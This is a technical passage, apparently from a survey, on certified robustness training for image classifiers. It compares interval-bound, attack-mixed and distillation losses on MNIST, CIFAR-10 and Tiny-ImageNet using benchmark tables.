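Measurements during training also support this account. The hBox loss jumped often early on, when many units were switching between stable and unstable, and less often later. The fixed-slope loss was highly sensitive from the first epochs. By the end of training, networks trained on hBox or CROWN had few jumps but were still less robust, so the jumps may have harmed training early on. The account may also explain why tight bounds do well at small radii, where fewer units are unstable, because only layers with unstable units add to the sensitivity.

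In a more direct test, they made IBP worse on purpose. One version widens every interval [l, u] to [l − ω, u + ω] before each ReLU. Other versions add a sawtooth between 0 and ω instead, so they are always tighter than the first version but jump F times per unit of l or u. Averages over four runs on the convolutional MNIST network were:

| Widening ω | Continuous | F = 1 | F = 100 | F = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
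| 0.5 | 82.0% | 83.1% | 82.0% | 81.9% |
| 1 | 80.0% | 81.8% | 79.9% | 57.0% |
| 2 | 73.4% | 78.3% | 68.0% | 11.3% |

A few jumps did no harm, and the tighter bound gave better results. With many large jumps, it gave much worse results, and training eventually failed. This is good evidence that a well-behaved loss can matter more than a tight bound, but it does not isolate the effect of the jumps. Between jumps, the sawtooth versions have a slope of 1 + ωF, about 1,000 for ω = 1 and F = 1,000, so steep gradients may also have contributed.

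Removing the bad properties from existing bounds was difficult. Holding CROWN's lower slope at 1, for example, eliminates the switch at w = 0 but creates a new jump where a unit becomes always off. Removing that jump makes the bound much looser. Both versions trained worse than CROWN, and none of the modifications Jovanović and colleagues tried beat IBP.

The full CROWN-IBP method, which ends training on plain IBP, worked better than keeping the tighter bound until the end. On MNIST at a perturbation radius of 0.3, certified accuracy was 77.9% rather than 70.5% for the dense network, and 86.6% rather than 75.4% for the convolutional one. Gowal and colleagues had already suggested using tighter relaxations early in training, when the intervals of large networks become extremely wide.

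### Smoothing the loss

If tight bounds fail because their losses are rough, smoothing those losses should make them trainable. *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations* (2024) tests this prediction. Gaussian loss smoothing replaces the loss at the weights θ with its average over random changes to them,

E[L(θ + σz)],

where z is standard normal noise. This average is smooth in θ even if L has jumps.

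Smoothing helps in the one-unit network. Averaging CROWN's bound over normal noise with σ = 0.2 gives the bound a slope of −1.07 at w = 0.1. Gradient ascent now lowers w, towards the side where the bound is 1, because the average includes values from beyond the jump.

The paper tests two ways of optimising the smoothed loss. PGPE needs only loss values at perturbed weights, so it works even with relaxations that have no gradient. RGS uses the relaxation's gradients and is much more efficient, but gradients alone can miss a jump. For example, averaging CROWN's slope over the same noise at w = 0.1 gives +0.69, which points the wrong way. The slope is 0 on one side of the jump and 1 on the other, and neither value includes the drop between them. A method that averages gradients should therefore help more with sensitivity than with discontinuity.

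With smoothing, tight relaxations outperformed state-of-the-art methods in many settings when all methods used the same network architecture. This supports the view that the shape of the loss caused the failure, since smoothing changes how training uses the relaxation, not the relaxation itself. Smoothing has not changed which bound works best overall. *CTBENCH*, published a year later, cites the smoothing results but still calls the interval relaxation the most effective for training. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, write that training on tighter relaxations consistently does worse than training on IBP.

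### What interval bounds can certify

Loose bounds also limit which functions a shallow network can learn with a certificate. In a network with one input and one hidden layer, each weighted unit either never falls or never rises as x increases, so IBP's lower bound takes the rising units at the left end of the interval and the falling units at the right end. The bound can therefore be no higher than the output at the left end minus the sum of the output's falls across the interval. The example network's gap is 0.5 at x = −1, rises to 2.5 and then falls by 1.5, so IBP's bound is at most 0.5 − 1.5 = −1.0 for any single-hidden-layer network that computes this gap on the region.

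One more layer removes the problem. Let the network output

0.5 + ReLU(m(x) − 0.5)

instead of m(x). Since m(x) is never below 0.5 in the region, the output there stays the same. IBP gives m(x) − 0.5 a range of −1.5 to 2.0, the ReLU cuts off the impossible negative part, and the final interval is 0.5 to 2.5, which is exact.

Baader, Mirman and Vechev proved in 2020 that IBP-certifiable networks can approximate any continuous function to any desired precision, as Jovanović and colleagues summarise the result. This is compatible with the proof that the triangle relaxation, and therefore IBP, can never be exact for the maximum of two inputs, because the theorem concerns only approximation. The network may be impractically large, and gradient descent may not find it. Still, the theorem suggests that the low certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 is not a fundamental limit of interval bounds.

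### Effects on weights, activations and accuracy

Under the recursion r′ = |W| r, every weight widens the intervals in proportion to its absolute value, even where the signs of the weights would let their effects cancel. The IBP loss therefore acts like a penalty on the absolute values of the weights, and a weight stays away from zero only if its benefit to classification outweighs the effect of the wider interval. Gowal and colleagues found that the first-layer filters of IBP networks were much sparser than those of ordinary networks, although the dual method of Wong and Kolter produced even sparser ones. They infer that IBP severely restricts a network's capacity, which is why larger networks tend to do better.

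Turning units off also narrows the intervals, since a unit that is off throughout the region has a radius of zero. If the bias of the second unit in the example network falls from −0.5 to −1, no input in the region can switch the unit on, and the IBP bound rises from −1.0 to 1.0 and becomes exact. This probably helps explain why, according to *CTBENCH*, certified networks have sparser activations than other networks.

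Melis and colleagues cite a related finding that IBP training, unlike training on other bounds, improves propagation tightness, a measure of how closely the intervals match the network's true range of outputs.

The benefit of IBP training is that a verifier can prove or disprove robustness for almost every image. In *CTBENCH*, the verifier certified 55.99% of CIFAR-10 images at 2/255 for a well-tuned IBP network. The network's accuracy under attack was 56.10%, so its true robust accuracy is known to within about 0.1 percentage points. A PGD-trained network of the same design had 72.41% accuracy under attack, but the verifier certified none of the first ten images, even with 1,000 seconds for each.

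The IBP network was less accurate on clean images, classifying 67.49% correctly, compared with 88.67% for the PGD-trained network and 91.27% after ordinary training. At 8/255, IBP's clean accuracy was 48.51% and its certified accuracy 35.28%, only about three points above what Gowal and colleagues had certified in 2018. *CTBENCH* finds that weakening IBP's regularising effect in the right way is crucial, especially at large radii. SABR and MTL-IBP weaken it by combining interval bounds with attacks.

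## Losses that combine attacks with certified bounds

The loss at an attacked point is a lower bound on the worst-case loss, and the IBP loss is an upper bound, so a loss between the two may be closer to the worst-case loss than either. On the example network with ε = 1, the FGSM loss is 0.313, the worst-case loss is 0.474 and the IBP loss is 1.313. But a mixture of the two bounds is generally not a bound itself, so a low value does not prove that the network is robust. Any proof has to come from a verifier run after training.

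This verifier can be much stronger than IBP. On the example network, IBP alone gives a lower bound of −1.0 on the gap, which doesn't establish whether the input is robust. A branch-and-bound verifier can split the interval at −0.5 and apply IBP to each part. Between −1 and −0.5 the right-hand unit stays off, and the gap is at least 0.5. Between −0.5 and 1 the left-hand unit stays off, and the gap is at least 1.0. Both bounds are positive, so a single split proves the input robust. Pure IBP training would keep changing the weights until IBP could prove this without the split, which usually lowers clean accuracy.

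In *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations*, De Palma, Bunel and colleagues (2023) trained a CIFAR-10 network for a radius of 2/255 with a loss that combines attacks with certified bounds. According to Kaulen and colleagues, CROWN's bounds alone certified 51.35% of the test images, while branch and bound certified 63.24%. At 8/255, the figures were 34.64% and 35.44%. Branch and bound helped far less at this radius, probably because the larger region contains too many unstable units to split.

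### One parameter from attack to bound

Several methods had already combined attacks with bounds in different ways. De Palma and colleagues proposed that the details matter less than having a single parameter that moves the loss all the way from one to the other. They call a family of losses L_α, with α between 0 and 1, expressive if it meets three conditions:

- L_0 is the adversarial loss and L_1 is the certified loss.
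- For every α, L_α lies between these two losses.
- L_α changes continuously with α and does not fall as α rises.

They built three simple examples from an attack and IBP. MTL-IBP, named after multi-task learning, is a weighted sum:

(1 − α)L_adv + αL_IBP.

Exp-IBP is a weighted geometric mean:

L_adv^(1−α) × L_IBP^α.

CC-IBP (CC stands for convex combination) mixes logit differences before applying the cross-entropy. For each wrong class, it adds 1 − α times the logit difference at the attacked point to α times the IBP lower bound on that difference, then computes the loss from these sums. For the same α, neither the Exp-IBP loss nor the CC-IBP loss can exceed the MTL-IBP loss.

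The table gives their values on the example network, with FGSM as the attack. It also shows that raising the left-hand coefficient from 4 to 40 leaves the FGSM loss at 0.313 but raises the true worst-case loss to 17.5.

| Loss | α = 0.1, coefficient 4 | α = 0.1, coefficient 40 | α that gives the true 0.474 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MTL-IBP | 0.413 | 2.18 | 0.16 |
| CC-IBP | 0.371 | 1.31 | 0.25 |
| Exp-IBP | 0.362 | 0.47 | 0.29 |

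All three losses increase because of the danger on the left, since IBP covers the whole region. MTL-IBP increases the most. The IBP loss grows about 14-fold, from 1.3 to 19, but Exp-IBP raises this factor to the power 0.1, so it grows by only 31%.

Before MTL-IBP, Gowal and his co-authors had mixed the IBP loss with the clean loss, and AdvIBP, from 2021, had combined it with the adversarial loss through a specialised optimiser. AdvIBP certified 48.34% of CIFAR-10 images at 2/255, compared with 63.24% for MTL-IBP. The AdvIBP paper also included a baseline that summed the two losses with equal weights and trained the network in stages. MTL-IBP with α = 0.5 uses the same formula, but at 8/255 IBP certified 34.61% of images for it and 26.22% for the baseline. De Palma and colleagues attribute the difference to the staged training and to their own use of Shi's initialisation and regulariser.

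### Small boxes and split networks

SABR, which Müller and colleagues introduced in 2023, applies IBP to only a small part of the perturbation region. One training step works as follows:

1. Run an attack to find a point with high loss.
2. Move this point inwards, if necessary, until a box of half-width λε around it fits inside the region.
3. Compute the IBP loss over this smaller box.

With λ = 0, the box is a single point and SABR gives the adversarial loss, while λ = 1 gives the full IBP loss. SABR is therefore also expressive, with λ playing the role of α. For CIFAR-10 at 2/255, SABR also shrinks the output interval of every ReLU towards zero by a constant factor, which further weakens the regularisation.

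On the example network, the usefulness of the small box depends on the attack. FGSM finds x = 1, so for λ = 0.1 the box runs from 0.8 to 1. The left-hand unit is off throughout this box, and the SABR loss is 0.313, the same as the FGSM loss. The SABR loss stays at 0.313 until λ exceeds 0.75, when the box first includes inputs that switch the left-hand unit on, and it equals the true worst-case loss of 0.474 only at λ = 0.81. If the attack finds x = −1, the box from −1 to −0.8 gives exactly 0.474. SABR adds little slack when λ is small, but it can miss the worst case if the attack does. MTL-IBP keeps a term for the whole region, and that term includes all of IBP's slack.

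TAPS, also from 2023, divides the network instead of the region. It uses IBP to enclose the activations of the early layers in a box, then runs PGD inside this box to search for the worst input to the later layers. The box contains combinations of activations that no real input produces, which raises the loss. This error is partly cancelled because PGD may miss the worst point in the box, which lowers the loss. TAPS runs a separate attack for each wrong class, because a certificate has to rule out all of them.

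Suppose we divide the example network just before its ReLUs. IBP gives the two pre-activations the ranges [−0.5, 1.5] and [−1.5, 0.5]. PGD from the centre of this box, (0.5, −0.5), raises the first value to 1.5 but does not move the second, because the second unit is off and its gradient is zero. The resulting gap is 1.0. From a random starting point, PGD has a 3/16 chance of starting where both units are on, and it then reaches the corner (1.5, 0.5), where the gap is −1.0. The true lowest gap, 0.5, lies between these two results. PGD returns it only if it starts where the first unit is off and the second is on, which has a 1/16 chance. STAPS runs TAPS on SABR's smaller box.

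### Choosing the weight

De Palma and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 networks with many values of α. Clean accuracy fell steadily as α rose, while certified accuracy under branch and bound could rise and then fall. For MTL-IBP, the best trade-offs were at α between 0.001 and 0.01 at radius 2/255, and around 0.5 at 8/255. This matches the verification results. At the smaller radius, branch and bound makes up for a weak IBP term, but at the larger one the network has to be easy to verify from the start.

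Researchers had previously assumed that the best combination is the one closest to the worst-case loss. De Palma and colleagues tested this on held-out CIFAR-10 images with CC-IBP, MTL-IBP and SABR. They replaced the true worst-case loss with an upper bound, which they computed by running branch and bound for 15 seconds on each logit difference. They defined the best network as the one with the lowest sum of clean loss and branch-and-bound loss.

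At 2/255, training losses above the branch-and-bound loss gave better results, and at 8/255 losses below it did, so the best network was not necessarily the one whose training loss was closest to it. The evidence is stronger at 2/255 because the branch-and-bound loss is an upper bound on the true worst-case loss, so a training loss above it must also be above the true loss. At 8/255, a training loss below the branch-and-bound loss could still be close to the true loss. These statistics cover only 100 images.

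The example network suggests one reason why closeness to the true worst-case loss may not help. With α = 0.16, MTL-IBP has almost exactly the right value but the wrong gradient. At the true worst point, x = −1, only the left-hand unit is on, so the true worst-case loss changes at a rate of 0.19 with the left-hand coefficient and does not depend on the right-hand one. For MTL-IBP, the corresponding rates are 0.06 and 0.51, so training would mainly weaken the right-hand unit, which does less damage.

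The attack can take little compute. De Palma and colleagues used a single step from a random starting point in every setting except CIFAR-10 at 2/255, where they used eight. Mao and colleagues offer an explanation in *CTBENCH*. They sampled inputs around MNIST images and counted the units that switched on or off. At a radius of 0.1, an IBP-trained network had about a third as many such units as one trained with a recent form of adversarial training. Fewer switching units mean fewer kinks in the loss, so a weak attack is less likely to go in the wrong direction.

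### Retuning every method

De Palma and colleagues reported large gains over published results. On Tiny-ImageNet at 1/255, CC-IBP reached 38.61% clean and 26.39% certified accuracy, compared with 28.98% and 22.16% for STAPS, the best earlier method. On ImageNet at 64 × 64 pixels and the same radius, Exp-IBP certified 13.30% of images, up from 6.13% for the original IBP. But much of the apparent progress came from tuning. When they tuned SABR themselves, it also improved markedly on both datasets and came close to the new losses.

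In *CTBENCH*, Mao and colleagues address this problem by implementing the main methods in one library and training them all on the same seven-layer convolutional network, with systematically tuned settings and the same verifier. They also corrected errors in how earlier code handled batch normalisation. In some implementations, the layer's statistics changed between the attack and the loss computation, so the attack targeted a slightly different network from the one being trained. To reduce overfitting, they adjusted the l1 penalty on the weights until training and validation performance roughly matched.

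Their clean and certified accuracies were:

| Training | CIFAR-10, 2/255: clean | Certified | CIFAR-10, 8/255: clean | Certified | Tiny-ImageNet, 1/255: clean | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 67.49% | 55.99% | 48.51% | 35.28% | 26.77% | 19.82% |
| CROWN-IBP | 67.60% | 57.11% | 48.25% | 32.59% | 28.44% | 22.14% |
| SABR | 77.86% | 63.61% | 52.71% | 35.34% | 30.58% | 20.96% |
| TAPS | 74.44% | 61.27% | 49.96% | 35.25% | 28.64% | 21.58% |
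| STAPS | 77.05% | 64.21% | 51.49% | 35.11% | 30.63% | 22.31% |
| MTL-IBP | 78.82% | 64.41% | 54.28% | 35.41% | 35.97% | 27.73% |

Retuning raised certified accuracy in almost every case and shrank the newer methods' lead over the older ones. At 8/255, MTL-IBP's lead over IBP in certified accuracy was 0.47 points as published and is 0.13 in this table. On MNIST at a radius of 0.3, the lead of the best recent method fell from 0.52 to 0.15 points. The lead stayed large at small radii, falling from 10.4 to 8.4 points on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 and from 8.2 to 7.9 points on Tiny-ImageNet.

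Even at a radius of 8/255, MTL-IBP has almost six points more clean accuracy than IBP at the same certified accuracy. Combining attacks with bounds therefore still helps at large radii, but mainly on unperturbed images.

Weaker regularisation also makes networks harder to verify. At 2/255, the MTL-IBP network classified 67.69% of images correctly under attack, so for about 3.3% of images the attack failed but the verifier could not prove robustness. For IBP this share was 0.1%.

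Mao and colleagues also compared certified accuracy with propagation tightness. At small radii, the networks with the highest certified accuracy had the lowest tightness, close to zero. IBP's intervals were very loose on these networks, and the certificates depended on the stronger verifier. At large radii, the two measures had no clear relationship, and networks with similar tightness could differ considerably in certified accuracy.

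The different losses mostly fail on the same images. At a radius of 0.3 on MNIST, networks from six certified training methods all failed to certify the same 452 of the 10,000 test images. If the methods failed independently, almost no images would fail under all six. Some images may be hard to certify whatever the loss, and Mao and colleagues suggest ordering training examples by difficulty.

### Comparing whole trade-off curves

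*CTBENCH* reports one network per method and setting, but changing α or λ can trade clean accuracy for certified accuracy. If one method has higher clean accuracy and another has higher certified accuracy, we cannot tell which loss is better by comparing one network from each. Kaulen and colleagues therefore compared Pareto fronts. A network is on the front if no other network in the comparison is at least as good on both measures and better on one.

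For each method and setting, they ran an automated search three times with 100 trials each. The search varied all the important training settings together, including the learning rate, the training radius and the length of the phase in which ε grows. Complete verification of every trial would have taken too long, so the search estimated certified accuracy with bounds that are quick to compute. They then ran a complete verifier only on the networks on the resulting fronts, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image.

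For comparison with *CTBENCH*, Kaulen and colleagues selected these networks from the fronts:

| Training | CIFAR-10, 2/255: clean | Certified | CIFAR-10, 8/255: clean | Certified | Tiny-ImageNet, 1/255: clean | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 69.18% | 55.99% | 50.98% | 35.35% | 32.12% | 21.60% |
| CROWN-IBP | 76.33% | 60.94% | 52.47% | 34.41% | 30.82% | 22.20% |
| SABR | 80.15% | 64.44% | 56.06% | 34.26% | 42.10% | 27.42% |
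| MTL-IBP | 79.87% | 64.54% | 54.18% | 35.27% | 39.75% | 30.67% |

At the two small radii, only SABR and MTL-IBP networks were on the combined front. SABR did better at high clean accuracy and MTL-IBP at high certified accuracy. Another SABR network at 2/255 reached 81.96% clean and 64.11% certified accuracy. On Tiny-ImageNet, *CTBENCH* had reported SABR almost seven points behind MTL-IBP in certified accuracy and also behind in clean accuracy. After the search, SABR was three points behind in certified accuracy but had higher clean accuracy, so *CTBENCH* had underestimated it despite being designed for fair tuning.

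At 8/255, all four methods contributed to the front, including plain IBP, and the differences were modest. Kaulen and colleagues describe IBP and CROWN-IBP as strongest there when clean accuracy has priority. Among the networks they tabulate, however, SABR has the highest clean accuracy and IBP the highest certified accuracy. The order of the methods at 8/255 is uncertain because repeated training runs varied with a standard deviation of up to 0.5 points, and the search trained each configuration only once, so lucky runs could end up on the front.

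The older methods improved partly because the search restored the gradual shift from the clean loss to the IBP loss, which later recipes had dropped. In that search, the amount of clean loss was among the most important settings for both IBP and CROWN-IBP. At 2/255, one CROWN-IBP network reached 76.78% clean and 59.86% certified accuracy, compared with 71.52% and 53.97% in the original paper.

Kaulen and colleagues followed the common practice of choosing settings by their results on the test set, which can make a method look better than it would be on new images. To measure the effect, they repeated the CIFAR-10 searches with a fifth of the training images set aside for validation. The fronts from test-set tuning were better throughout for every method at 2/255, and better almost everywhere at 8/255. Part of the difference could be because the validation split may have left fewer images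 for training. Still, most published certified accuracies, including those in both tables, are probably somewhat too high.

Verification takes a large share of the computation. At 2/255, checking the MTL-IBP front took 1,311 hours. A limit of 100 seconds per image reduced this to 208 hours and left the front unchanged, so the longer limit was not needed to rank the networks.

At 8/255, SortNet, a specialised architecture with a built-in Lipschitz constant of 1, has higher certified accuracy than any of these methods. It reached 40.39%, about five points more than the best ReLU networks, with a clean accuracy of 54.84%. At 2/255 its certified accuracy was only 56.94%, well below that of SABR and MTL-IBP.

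### Learning from a robust teacher

Adversarially trained networks have much higher clean accuracy than certified ones, but verifiers can prove almost nothing about them. Distillation tries to transfer some of their accuracy to a student that a verifier can handle. De Palma (2026), in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, introduced CC-Dist, which compares the activations just before the last linear layer. If h is the student's vector of activations and h_T the teacher's, the ideal penalty is the largest value of

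‖h(x′) − h_T(x)‖₂²

over all x′ in the perturbation region. An attacked input gives a lower bound on this maximum. IBP gives an upper bound, because the largest distance in each coordinate occurs at one end of the student's interval. CC-Dist moves between the two bounds with the same α as CC-IBP and adds the result to the CC-IBP loss.

Suppose the teacher and student in the example network both have activations (0.5, 0) at x = 0. At the FGSM point the student's activations are (1.5, 0), which gives a squared distance of 1. This happens to be the true maximum. The IBP intervals [0, 1.5] and [0, 0.5] give a bound of 1 + 0.25 = 1.25.

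AD-CERT, from Melis and colleagues, uses the teacher's class probabilities and keeps them out of the interval bounds:

(1 − α)KL(p_T(x) ‖ p_S(x_adv)) + αL_IBP.

Here p_T and p_S are the teacher's and student's probabilities, and x_adv is an image attacked to fool the student. The divergence replaces the adversarial loss in MTL-IBP. It has the same gradient as cross-entropy on the attacked image with the teacher's probabilities in place of the true label, so it gives the student a finite target. If the teacher's score gap is 2, the divergence is smallest when the student's gap at the attacked point is also 2, whereas cross-entropy with the true label keeps falling as the gap grows.

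AD-CERT is not an expressive loss. With such a teacher, the divergence on the example network is 0.067 at the FGSM point, and AD-CERT with α = 0.1 is 0.192, less than the adversarial loss of 0.313. The published results were nevertheless close to those of the best expressive losses:

| Training | CIFAR-10, 2/255: clean | Certified | CIFAR-10, 8/255: clean | Certified | Tiny-ImageNet, 1/255: clean | Certified |
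|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC-Dist, as published | 81.55% | 64.60% | 55.13% | 35.52% | 43.78% | 27.88% |
| CC-Dist, rerun by Melis and colleagues | 81.04% | 59.80% | 54.32% | 34.55% | 43.79% | 23.57% |
| AD-CERT | 79.21% | 65.08% | 53.69% | 35.84% | 40.06% | 28.19% |

Melis and colleagues report that AD-CERT's certified accuracy is up to 5.4 points higher than CC-Dist's in a controlled comparison with the same teacher and verifier. But they ran CC-Dist with the settings they had used for AD-CERT, and CC-Dist's certified accuracy at 2/255 was almost five points below its published figure. Compared with the published CC-Dist results at 2/255, AD-CERT's certified accuracy is only half a point higher, and its clean accuracy is 2.3 points lower.

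They also claim the best certified accuracy among ReLU networks, based mainly on a comparison with *CTBENCH*. The later search by Kaulen and colleagues weakens this claim. On Tiny-ImageNet, their MTL-IBP network certified 30.67% of images, 2.5 points more than AD-CERT, with nearly the same clean accuracy. On CIFAR-10, AD-CERT certifies about half a point more than the retuned MTL-IBP networks at both radii, with slightly lower clean accuracy. CC-Dist's strongest result is on Tiny-ImageNet, where it beats the tabulated SABR network by 1.7 points in clean accuracy and 0.5 in certified accuracy. A fair test of distillation would use the same search for losses with and without a teacher.

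The teacher's outputs help only if the student also trains on attacked images. Melis and colleagues removed the IBP term and trained CIFAR-10 students at 2/255 to match a teacher with 72.41% accuracy under AutoAttack. Students trained to match the teacher on clean images alone reached 30.72%, while those trained to match their outputs on attacked images to the teacher's outputs on clean ones reached 73.62%. At 8/255, matching on clean images alone gave only 0.52%.

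Certification lowers accuracy even with a good teacher. At 2/255, the AD-CERT student's clean accuracy was 9.5 points below its teacher's, and its accuracy under AutoAttack was 4.0 points below. At 8/255, the gaps were 19.9 and 5.3 points.

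## How the three families compare in guarantees, accuracy and cost

All three families replace the worst-case loss, but with different quantities, so they differ in what they prove and in how they fail:

| | Gradient penalties | Margin losses | Certified losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantity controlled | Size of the input gradient, or its change near x | Distance to the decision boundary, or the score gap | Lowest score gap over a convex set containing all reachable activations |
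| Relation to the worst-case loss | Usually neither bound | Usually neither bound; an upper bound with a valid Lipschitz constant | Upper bound |
| Fixed training radius | Optional for the gradient norm; needed for GradAlign, LLR and ELLE | Not needed for distance losses, which set a target distance; needed for TRADES | Needed |
| Extra computation | Second derivatives, or a few extra passes | From one gradient to a search of about 20 steps | About two forward passes for IBP; far more for the dual bound |
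| Typical failure | High loss away from x; gradient masking | Overestimated distances; gradient masking through large logits | Loose bounds that lower clean accuracy |

Losses that mix an attack with IBP, such as MTL-IBP and Exp-IBP, are not upper bounds on the worst-case loss either, and they shift some of the computation from training to verification. Their networks train about as fast as adversarially trained ones, but a complete verifier may then need many minutes per image to prove robustness.

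### Certified losses against catastrophic overfitting

A loss from one family can sometimes solve another family's problem. GradAlign and ELLE prevent catastrophic overfitting by keeping the loss nearly linear in the perturbation region, and such networks also tend to have tighter interval bounds. In *On Using Certified Training towards Empirical Robustness*, De Palma and colleagues measured this on CIFAR-10 with CNN-7, a seven-layer convolutional network common in certified training. At a radius of 24/255, the average IBP loss was 3.3 million after N-FGSM training, 213,000 after five-step PGD training and 26,000 after ten-step PGD training.

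With ten classes, an image that IBP certifies has an IBP loss of at most log 10, or about 2.3, and all of these values are far higher. Linearity does not guarantee a small IBP loss. If two units both compute x and the output is their difference, the output is always zero, but IBP gives it a range of −2ε to 2ε. Still, the correlation suggested testing whether training to lower the IBP loss directly stops the collapse.

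De Palma and colleagues added certified losses to plain FGSM training of a PreActResNet-18 for 30 epochs. Without these losses, accuracy under PGD fell to almost zero about halfway through training at a radius of 8/255, and by the third epoch at 24/255. MTL-IBP, Exp-IBP and a new penalty called ForwAbs all prevented the collapse at both radii. They also worked when a smooth activation replaced the ReLUs. The researchers chose the coefficients for the main FGSM runs on the test images, so these runs show that the losses can prevent collapse but don't give a fair estimate of accuracy.

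### The ForwAbs penalty

IBP roughly doubles the time of a forward pass, which is a noticeable addition to single-step training. ForwAbs, short for "forward pass in absolute value", replaces the interval bounds with a simpler quantity. For a network with n linear layers and weights W¹, ..., Wⁿ, it computes

δ¹ = 2ε|W¹|1 and δᵏ = |Wᵏ|δᵏ⁻¹ for k = 2, ..., n,

where 1 is a vector of ones. The training loss is

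L_adv + λ Σ_i δⁿ_i,

with the sum taken over the outputs. The first vector, δ¹, contains the exact widths of the intervals after the first layer. Each later step passes the widths on as if every ReLU were always on. Since a ReLU never widens an interval, the result is an upper bound on the width of the IBP interval.

For the linear classifier with w = (3, −1) and ε = 0.1, the ForwAbs penalty is 2 × 0.1 × 4 = 0.8, which equals the width of the range from 1.6 to 2.4. On the example network with ε = 1, both hidden widths are 2 and the output width is 2 + 4 × 2 = 10, while the IBP interval from −1.0 to 2.5 is only 3.5 wide. Raising the left-hand coefficient from 4 to 40 increases the ForwAbs penalty to 82, so it reflects the danger that a gradient penalty at x = 0 misses.

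The ForwAbs penalty does not depend on the biases or the image. Lowering the second unit's bias from −0.5 to −1 turns that unit off throughout the region and makes the IBP bound exact, but ForwAbs stays at 10. ForwAbs can therefore only shrink weights, whereas IBP training can also switch units off. An ordinary l1 penalty adds up the absolute weights, while ForwAbs multiplies them along each path through the network. A strong l1 penalty did not lower the IBP loss nearly as much in the same experiment.

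### Deep networks and exploding bounds

The three losses behave differently on deep networks because interval bounds grow with depth. Before training, at a radius of 24/255, the average IBP loss was about 11,000 on the five-layer CNN-5, 870,000 on CNN-7 and 2.2 × 10¹⁶ on PreActResNet-18.

MTL-IBP adds a multiple of the IBP loss to the adversarial loss. A weight small enough for the start of training is too small later. With the weight of 10⁻⁸ that De Palma and colleagues used on the PreActResNet-18, an IBP loss of 10 contributes only 0.0000001. Exp-IBP raises the IBP loss to a small power. With α = 0.02, a loss of 2.2 × 10¹⁶ becomes a factor of about 2.1, and further reductions still matter. When De Palma and colleagues tuned both methods for certification at 8/255, IBP verified almost 20% of the validation images as robust after Exp-IBP training and practically none after MTL-IBP training.

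ForwAbs has the same problem of scale. Its best coefficients ranged from about 10⁻²⁴ on the PreActResNet-18 to 10⁻⁸ on CNN-5. The first search on CNN-5 covered only large coefficients, and the one chosen was a billion times larger than the best. It gave many certificates but low accuracy under attack.

### Accuracy against multi-step training

For the more realistic comparison, De Palma and colleagues combined each loss with N-FGSM and chose the coefficients on held-out images to maximise accuracy under AutoAttack. After 30 epochs of training on CIFAR-10 at 24/255, AutoAttack gave these accuracies, averaged over five runs:

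| Network | Exp-IBP | ForwAbs | PGD-5 | PGD-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PreActResNet-18 | 13.67% | 12.92% | 12.39% | 15.83% |
| CNN-7 | 14.50% | 14.98% | 13.29% | 16.03% |
| CNN-5 | 15.26% | 14.36% | 12.94% | 15.28% |

Exp-IBP and ForwAbs beat PGD-5 on every network, though their lead on the PreActResNet-18 is within the variation between runs. Exp-IBP matches PGD-10 only on the shallowest network, where the bounds are tightest. On the PreActResNet-18, both losses also substantially reduce robustness at 12/255, because the coefficients tuned for 24/255 were too strong.

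ForwAbs added little to the run time of N-FGSM. MTL-IBP and Exp-IBP took slightly less time than PGD-5, and PGD-10 took almost twice as long as PGD-5.

With 160 epochs, a gradually growing radius and CNN-7, certified losses did better:

| Training | Clean, 8/255 | AutoAttack, 8/255 | Clean, 16/255 | AutoAttack, 16/255 | Clean, 24/255 | AutoAttack, 24/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| N-FGSM | 77.28% | 37.76% | 62.38% | 7.13% | 57.46% | 0.23% |
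| ForwAbs | 74.26% | 37.92% | 46.54% | 17.61% | 30.15% | 14.39% |
| Exp-IBP | 76.30% | 38.44% | 31.30% | 20.72% | 23.03% | 14.79% |
| Pure IBP | 39.37% | 29.43% | 31.65% | 21.72% | 23.51% | 16.73% |
| PGD-5 | 79.81% | 37.32% | 64.07% | 18.19% | 49.31% | 11.47% |
| PGD-10 | 77.07% | 40.14% | 58.44% | 21.13% | 39.99% | 15.14% |

Pure IBP, which uses no attack, has the highest robust accuracy of these methods at 16/255 and 24/255. At 16/255 it leads PGD-10 by only 0.6 points, which is within the uncertainty of the averages, and its clean accuracy is 27 points lower. Unlike PGD-10, it also provides a guarantee, because interval bounds alone prove 21.62% of the images robust, nearly matching its robust accuracy of 21.72%.

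Robust accuracy at 24/255 is also close to 10%, which a classifier can reach on CIFAR-10 at any radius by giving every image the same label. PGD-5 is barely above that, and the best result is less than seven points above it. At 32/255, *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports 11.48% for a PreActResNet-18 trained with PGD-10. Results at large radii are therefore useful for checking whether a method collapses, but they are weak evidence that it yields a usable classifier.

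The advantage disappears on CIFAR-100. At 24/255 on the long schedule, PGD-10 reached 6.15% and PGD-5 5.52%, compared with 4.31% for ForwAbs and 3.78% for IBP. On SVHN with the PreActResNet-18, N-FGSM did not collapse on its own, but adding MTL-IBP seems to have caused a collapse at 12/255. De Palma and colleagues attribute this to MTL-IBP's extreme sensitivity on deep networks.

The comparison used ELLE-A, not GradAlign, to represent the linearity penalties. On CIFAR-10 with the PreActResNet-18, all three certified losses matched or exceeded ELLE-A's robustness at radii of 20/255 and above. On CIFAR-100, ELLE-A was much more robust at every radius. It also usually preserved more clean accuracy. ELLE-A ran slightly faster than MTL-IBP and Exp-IBP and considerably slower than ForwAbs. These timings come from an older graphics card that handles ELLE's batched forward passes less efficiently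 than the card used in the original ELLE paper. GradAlign would probably give similar accuracy results, since Abad Rocamora and colleagues measured it within a point of ELLE-A under AutoAttack.

De Palma and colleagues also tested early stopping, tracking N-FGSM's accuracy under 50 PGD steps on 1,000 held-out images and keeping the best network from each run. On CIFAR-10 at 20/255, these networks averaged 12.80% under AutoAttack, below the final networks from Exp-IBP (15.88%) and ForwAbs (14.22%). On CIFAR-100 at 24/255, early stopping reached 4.34%, slightly better than either method.

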